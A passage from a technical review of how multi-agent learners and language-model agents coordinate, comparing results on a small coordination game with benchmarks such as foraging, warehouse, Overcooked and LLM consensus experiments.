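With a discount factor of 0.95, the guarantee is weak for small neighbourhoods. Reducing the gap to 1% of the largest possible return would require a κ of 89 links, compared with six for a discount factor of 0.5. The actual error may be far smaller, particularly in the coordination game, where an agent's position affects others' later moves only if their policies respond to it.

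Shibl and Gupta also describe the ordinary natural gradient as converging to the optimal equilibrium. The theorem they cite, by Fox and colleagues, guarantees only convergence to an equilibrium, and two agents that almost always aim for 1 at the start are a counterexample to Shibl and Gupta's claim. Local information may make learning practical in a large group, but it doesn't by itself lead the group to the optimal equilibrium.

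This method does not help with the published coordination game, because the game's reward depends on every agent's position, which makes every agent a neighbour of every other. To benefit from the method, a designer would have to replace the group-wide reward with one for neighbouring pairs, which would change the task from reaching one general agreement to reaching many local ones.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies players that observe only their own costs, with congestion games as the main application. It aims to avoid exponential dependence on the number of players "when the game structure permits". An agent that keeps a separate row for every global state cannot benefit from such structure, because its table doubles in size with each new partner.

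## What a result on the game says about other cooperative tasks

The coordination game tests whether agents with a common goal settle on the best of several conventions. Many cooperative tasks contain this problem, but usually alongside others. A team of robots that delivers few or no parcels may have settled on a bad convention. Or the robots may be unable to see each other, or may never have completed a delivery by chance and so have nothing to learn from.

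### Difficulties the game leaves out

Most tests of these other difficulties appear in two benchmark studies, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues) and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025). *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of small games for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners.

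| Missing difficulty | Test that includes it | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial observation | Level-Based Foraging with limited sight | How much food agents collect when they must find it and often lift it together |
| Long sequences of dependent moves | Multi-Robot Warehouse | Deliveries by robots that earn nothing until a requested shelf arrives |
| Division of labour | Overcooked | Soups delivered by two cooks who must split the work as they go |
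| Communication | Speaker-Listener | How close one agent gets to a target that only its partner can identify |
| Unfamiliar partners | Cat & Dog | The joint score of agents from different developers |
| Learning from samples | Repeated Climbing and penalty games | The total payoff of agents that learn only from play |

Most of these tests combine several difficulties, but Papoudakis and colleagues ran the same foraging task with full and limited sight. The task had three agents and three food items on a 10×10 grid, and a score of 1 means the agents collected all the food. Limiting their sight to two squares lowered MAPPO's score from 0.99 to 0.72. The score of MAA2C, a simpler policy gradient method that also uses a shared value estimate during training, fell only from 1.00 to 0.96. A good result with full sight therefore doesn't show how well an algorithm performs with limited sight.

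Experimenters can use the coordination game to test how agents perform with unfamiliar partners, with almost no extra work. They take agent 1 from one training run and agent 2 from another, and compute their return together, which researchers call cross-play. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of 0.1, an agent that always aims for 0 and a partner that always aims for 1 earn 19% of the best return. Suppose 17% of runs end at 1, as in the earlier calculation for agents that ignore the global state. Agents then average 92% of the best return with the partners they trained with, but 76% in cross-play. The published experiments on the game report only scores with training partners.

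### An early benchmark with matrix games

In 2021, when the field had few common tests, Papoudakis and colleagues published their comparison of nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five random seeds each. The tasks included Claus and Boutilier's matrix games, repeated for 25 rounds, as well as foraging, warehouse, navigation and StarCraft tasks.

In the penalty game, all nine algorithms earned essentially the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty for mismatches. When the agents lost 25 or more for aiming at different good agreements, all nine earned about 50, the total for the safe agreement worth 2 per round. Agents that learn from samples can avoid this failure. With a penalty of 100, Matignon and colleagues' carefully tuned Q-learners found one of the best agreements in 97% of trials.

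In the Climbing game, the best agreement is worth 275 over 25 rounds, or 11 per round. Four of the nine algorithms earned 175 in every run, or 7 per round. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195. Its published mean and spread are consistent with two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5. If so, it earned less than those four algorithms in two of its five runs, despite its higher average.

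Results in the matrix games did not predict how the algorithms would rank on larger tasks. All nine algorithms tied in the penalty game, but in a warehouse with four robots MAPPO scored 49 and QMIX scored 0.3. MAPPO led in all three warehouse tasks, so an experimenter who rejected it for failing the penalty game would have discarded the best method for the warehouse.

### StarCraft leaders on other tasks

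Since then, many researchers have tested new algorithms mainly on StarCraft battles and simulated football, where a team of learners plays against programmed opponents. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked whether algorithms that do well there also do well on tasks without opponents. They ran 11 algorithms on 21 such tasks, with five seeds each and 5 million to 100 million training steps.

The table shows some of the results. EMC, MASER, EOI and CDS add rewards or goals to encourage exploration, and all four had done well on StarCraft, football or both. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

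| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | EMC | MASER | EOI | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30×30 grid | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, small layout | 1.4 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, tiny layout | 6.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 27.4 |
| Cooperative Pong | 0 | 13 | 200 | 197 | 104 | −2 | 197 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 187 |
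| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −547 | −494 | −3,462 | −12,348 | −5,257 | −9,221 | −8,068 |

EMC, MASER and EOI did worse than the standard methods on most benchmarks, including tasks with rare rewards, where better exploration should help most. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that EMC and MASER fail because they use value estimates to decide what to explore. When agents almost never earn a reward, these estimates contain little useful information and can send agents towards irrelevant goals. CDS did better and was among the best methods in the warehouse and a navigation task.

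No algorithm was best on every task. MAA2C led in the largest foraging tasks but scored about zero in Cooperative Pong, where QMIX reached almost 200. Rankings also changed within the same environment. MAPPO led the warehouse tasks in 2021, but HAPPO and CDS outperformed it in a harder four-robot version.

The extra exploration could also make training much slower. EMC took an average of 19 days to train on the warehouse tasks, compared with nine hours for MAA2C.

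The study is good evidence that a high StarCraft score doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but weaker evidence about why. For the newly added algorithms, Papadopoulos and colleagues used settings the original papers recommended for difficult tasks and did little further tuning. They report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences, but some of the poor scores may still reflect unsuitable settings. The study also didn't rerun the StarCraft or football tasks, so its comparison with successes on those tasks relies on earlier papers.

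### The case for small games and the case for large ones

The simplest argument for a small game is that it takes little computing time. Papoudakis and colleagues used 138,916 processor hours, or about 16 years on one processor core, not counting the search for good settings. A two-agent run of Chen and colleagues' game takes about 30 seconds, and the experimenter can compare its result with an exact optimum.

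A small game can also reveal the cause of a failure that recurs in a larger one. The best evidence comes from Hayler and colleagues' work on language models, which generate text and can act as agents by choosing moves from a written description. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed on what it means. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5. If Bob guesses from the light without knowing what it means, the pair averages zero. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

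Several models used the light anyway. Some turned it on for both animals, so it carried no information. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 thought it naturally meant dog. Hayler and colleagues then tested the models on a reduced version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Most failures again came from conventions that only one player followed. For example, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving the hint did not.

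To address this cause, Hayler and colleagues gave all agents the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. Pairs then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine small games. However, the instruction also discouraged agents from forming useful conventions during a game.

Hayler and colleagues call success on their small games "necessary but not sufficient" for reliable coordination in the real world. Their Hanabi result supports this for tasks that depend on hints, though some overlap was likely because Cat & Dog is a simplified version of Hanabi. MAPPO failed the penalty game but succeeded in the warehouse, so the claim doesn't hold for every pair of tasks. A small game is a necessary test only if the larger task contains the same difficulty and agents can't avoid it.

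The argument for large environments is that some difficulties appear only in combination. In Overcooked, for example, MAA2C scored 287 in the Cramped Room after 40 million training steps but only 0.1 in the Coordination Ring after 100 million. Two agents cook the same kind of soup in both kitchens, but in the ring they must also carry ingredients, soup and dishes between distant points along a narrow loop without blocking each other, which none of the 11 algorithms learned to do.

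The warehouse results show that limited sight and team size matter in combination. IPPO is a version of MAPPO whose agents learn without a shared value estimate. Papoudakis and colleagues measured almost equal scores with two robots, 20 for IPPO and 21 for MAPPO, but scores of 32 and 49 with four robots in the same layout. Each robot sees only a 3×3 area around itself, which matters more when there are enough robots to get stuck in the narrow passages. Limited sight or a larger team alone would not necessarily have separated the two methods.

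A large environment therefore exposes more failures, but their causes are easier to identify in a small game. An experimenter can't tell from the ring's scores alone whether the cooks failed to discover the recipe, divide the work or get past each other, but could find out by adding one difficulty at a time to a simpler kitchen. The same approach would work in the coordination game, for example by hiding the partner's local state or making agents take several steps to change places.

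### One method on several tasks

Only Chen and Zhang directly compare the coordination game with larger tasks. They ran their method with learned connections, described earlier, on the game, the Aloha message-sending task and two StarCraft scenarios. The table shows the share of possible connections in use when training did not directly penalise or reward connections.

| Task | Agents | Possible connections | Share in use after training | Calculated number in use |
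|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 2 | 1 | 55% | 0.6 |
| Coordination game | 5 | 10 | 53% | 5 |
| Aloha | 10 | 45 | 62% | 28 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 10 | 45 | About 70% | About 32 |
| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 15 | Almost 100% | Almost 15 |

The share started at 50% in the coordination game and Aloha, so the network had little to gain from adding connections in the game. Chen and Zhang suggest that seeing others' actions may matter more in Aloha, which fits the structure of the tasks. Once agents in the coordination game have agreed on 0, they need no further information. In Aloha, new messages keep arriving at random, and each island must decide again whether it can send without a collision.

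In one case, an island saw that two nearby islands would stay silent and that a third would send but was too far away to interfere, so it sent its own message. Independent agents in the same situation were more cautious, and the group sent one fewer message.

Group size can't explain the whole pattern, because the six-agent StarCraft team used a larger share than either ten-agent team. The tasks also differ in what agents could observe, which was the global state in the coordination game and only part of it in the others. In Aloha, a connection also gave an agent the other agent's observations. The percentages come from 50 seeds in the coordination game, 10 in Aloha and 5 in each StarCraft scenario.

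A high share also doesn't prove that agents need the connections permanently. The StarCraft teams that gradually lost their connections still outperformed independently trained ones. The comparison therefore suggests that results on the game understate how useful it is to see others' choices, but it doesn't measure by how much.

### Agreement among language models

Recent experiments test whether groups of language models can agree on a number, colour or word. These tasks resemble the coordination game, but most of the agents reach agreement by exchanging messages, copying choices they can see or using a record of past rounds in their instructions, rather than by adjusting their policies to earn more reward.

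*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied agreement by conversation. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents started with different numbers between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number and explained it to the others. The group succeeded if all its members settled on one of the starting numbers and voted to stop within 50 rounds.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile agents succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failed groups ran out of time. The choice of model mattered more than group size, with Qwen3-14B succeeding in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents that hostile agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models were much weaker than the best available at the time, so these rates don't show what stronger models can do.

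A stronger model did much better in a harder game. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and gave them 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half preferred each colour. Each agent was promised £0.20 if the group agreed on its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group agreed on the other and nothing if it didn't agree. The agents therefore don't share one reward, but the promised total is £6.30 whichever colour they agree on, so the game doesn't test whether they can find the better agreement, only whether they can reach one.

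Six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, or 8%. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180, or 72%, although it played only some of the conditions. The table gives its successes out of 30 games.

| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents with many connections | 28 | 30 |
| Small world, with some long-distance connections | 23 | 30 |
| Nine tight groups of four | 0 | 18 |

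Without messages, agents see only their neighbours' colours. In the network of tight groups, each group can agree internally while disagreeing with the next, and an agent that switches alone only creates a mismatch with its neighbours. ChatGPT often used messages to pass on information about more distant agents, which helped whole groups switch together. Conversation helped only some of the open models. When every message reached the whole network, the smallest Qwen model reached agreement in all 30 games and Mistral Large in 28, but three larger models never did.

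Agents that talk may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human discussion groups with simulated versions of them. Of the human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of their simulated versions using a chat model and 96% of those using a reasoning model. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to show that a group has chosen well.

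Other agents reach agreement without conversation. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent a list of everyone's current choice between two equally good options and asked it to choose again. The agents received no reward. Groups of 50 agents reached agreement in all 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, but never with Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

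For most of the models, the probability of choosing option A was close to

½ × [tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If three quarters of the group favour A, an agent with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time. Full agreement requires a β of about 2 in a group of 50 and 3.5 in a group of 1,000. Because β usually falls as groups grow, many models have a maximum workable group size. De Marzo and colleagues put it at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

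Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, came closer to learning from reward. They repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and asked each to choose one of ten letters. A match raised both agents' scores and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent's instructions included its last five results and its score, but its weights never changed. Groups settled on one letter with all four models tested, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

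Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the language models may be reproducing what they learned from their training data. Gradient learners that start from random policies have no such knowledge. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues point out that groups favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference. This makes recall a less complete explanation but doesn't rule out an influence from training data.

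Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined which convention a group adopts. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible five-round history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Nearly all groups agreed on a word, and larger groups more consistently chose the same one. That word could differ from the one individual agents preferred. With one pair of words, the group's preference reversed in groups of six or more Llama agents. Both words earned the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would abandon a favoured word for one with a higher reward.

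In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, players can agree on a better or a worse option. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, but another is marked with a big red arrow. Each model wrote a program to play both roles, and the researchers paired programs written separately. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paid lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. The models treated different clues as the obvious meeting point, a problem that doesn't arise for learners that see only numbered states.

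*DICE* (2026) identifies the choice between several equilibria as a major cause of instability in language-model teams. Its remedy is to make the agents' choices random enough that only one equilibrium remains. Transition noise above 0.374 also leaves only one equilibrium in the two-agent game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In that game the better equilibrium remains, but in a game with penalties for near misses it could be the worse one.

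Training can also change how language models coordinate. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), models rarely reached a Nash equilibrium before fine-tuning, but afterwards they consistently settled on one equilibrium in games that required coordination. The fine-tuning combined correct answers, feedback from a language model and reinforcement learning from preferences, so reward alone may not explain the improvement. Reaching an equilibrium is also a weaker test than finding the best one.
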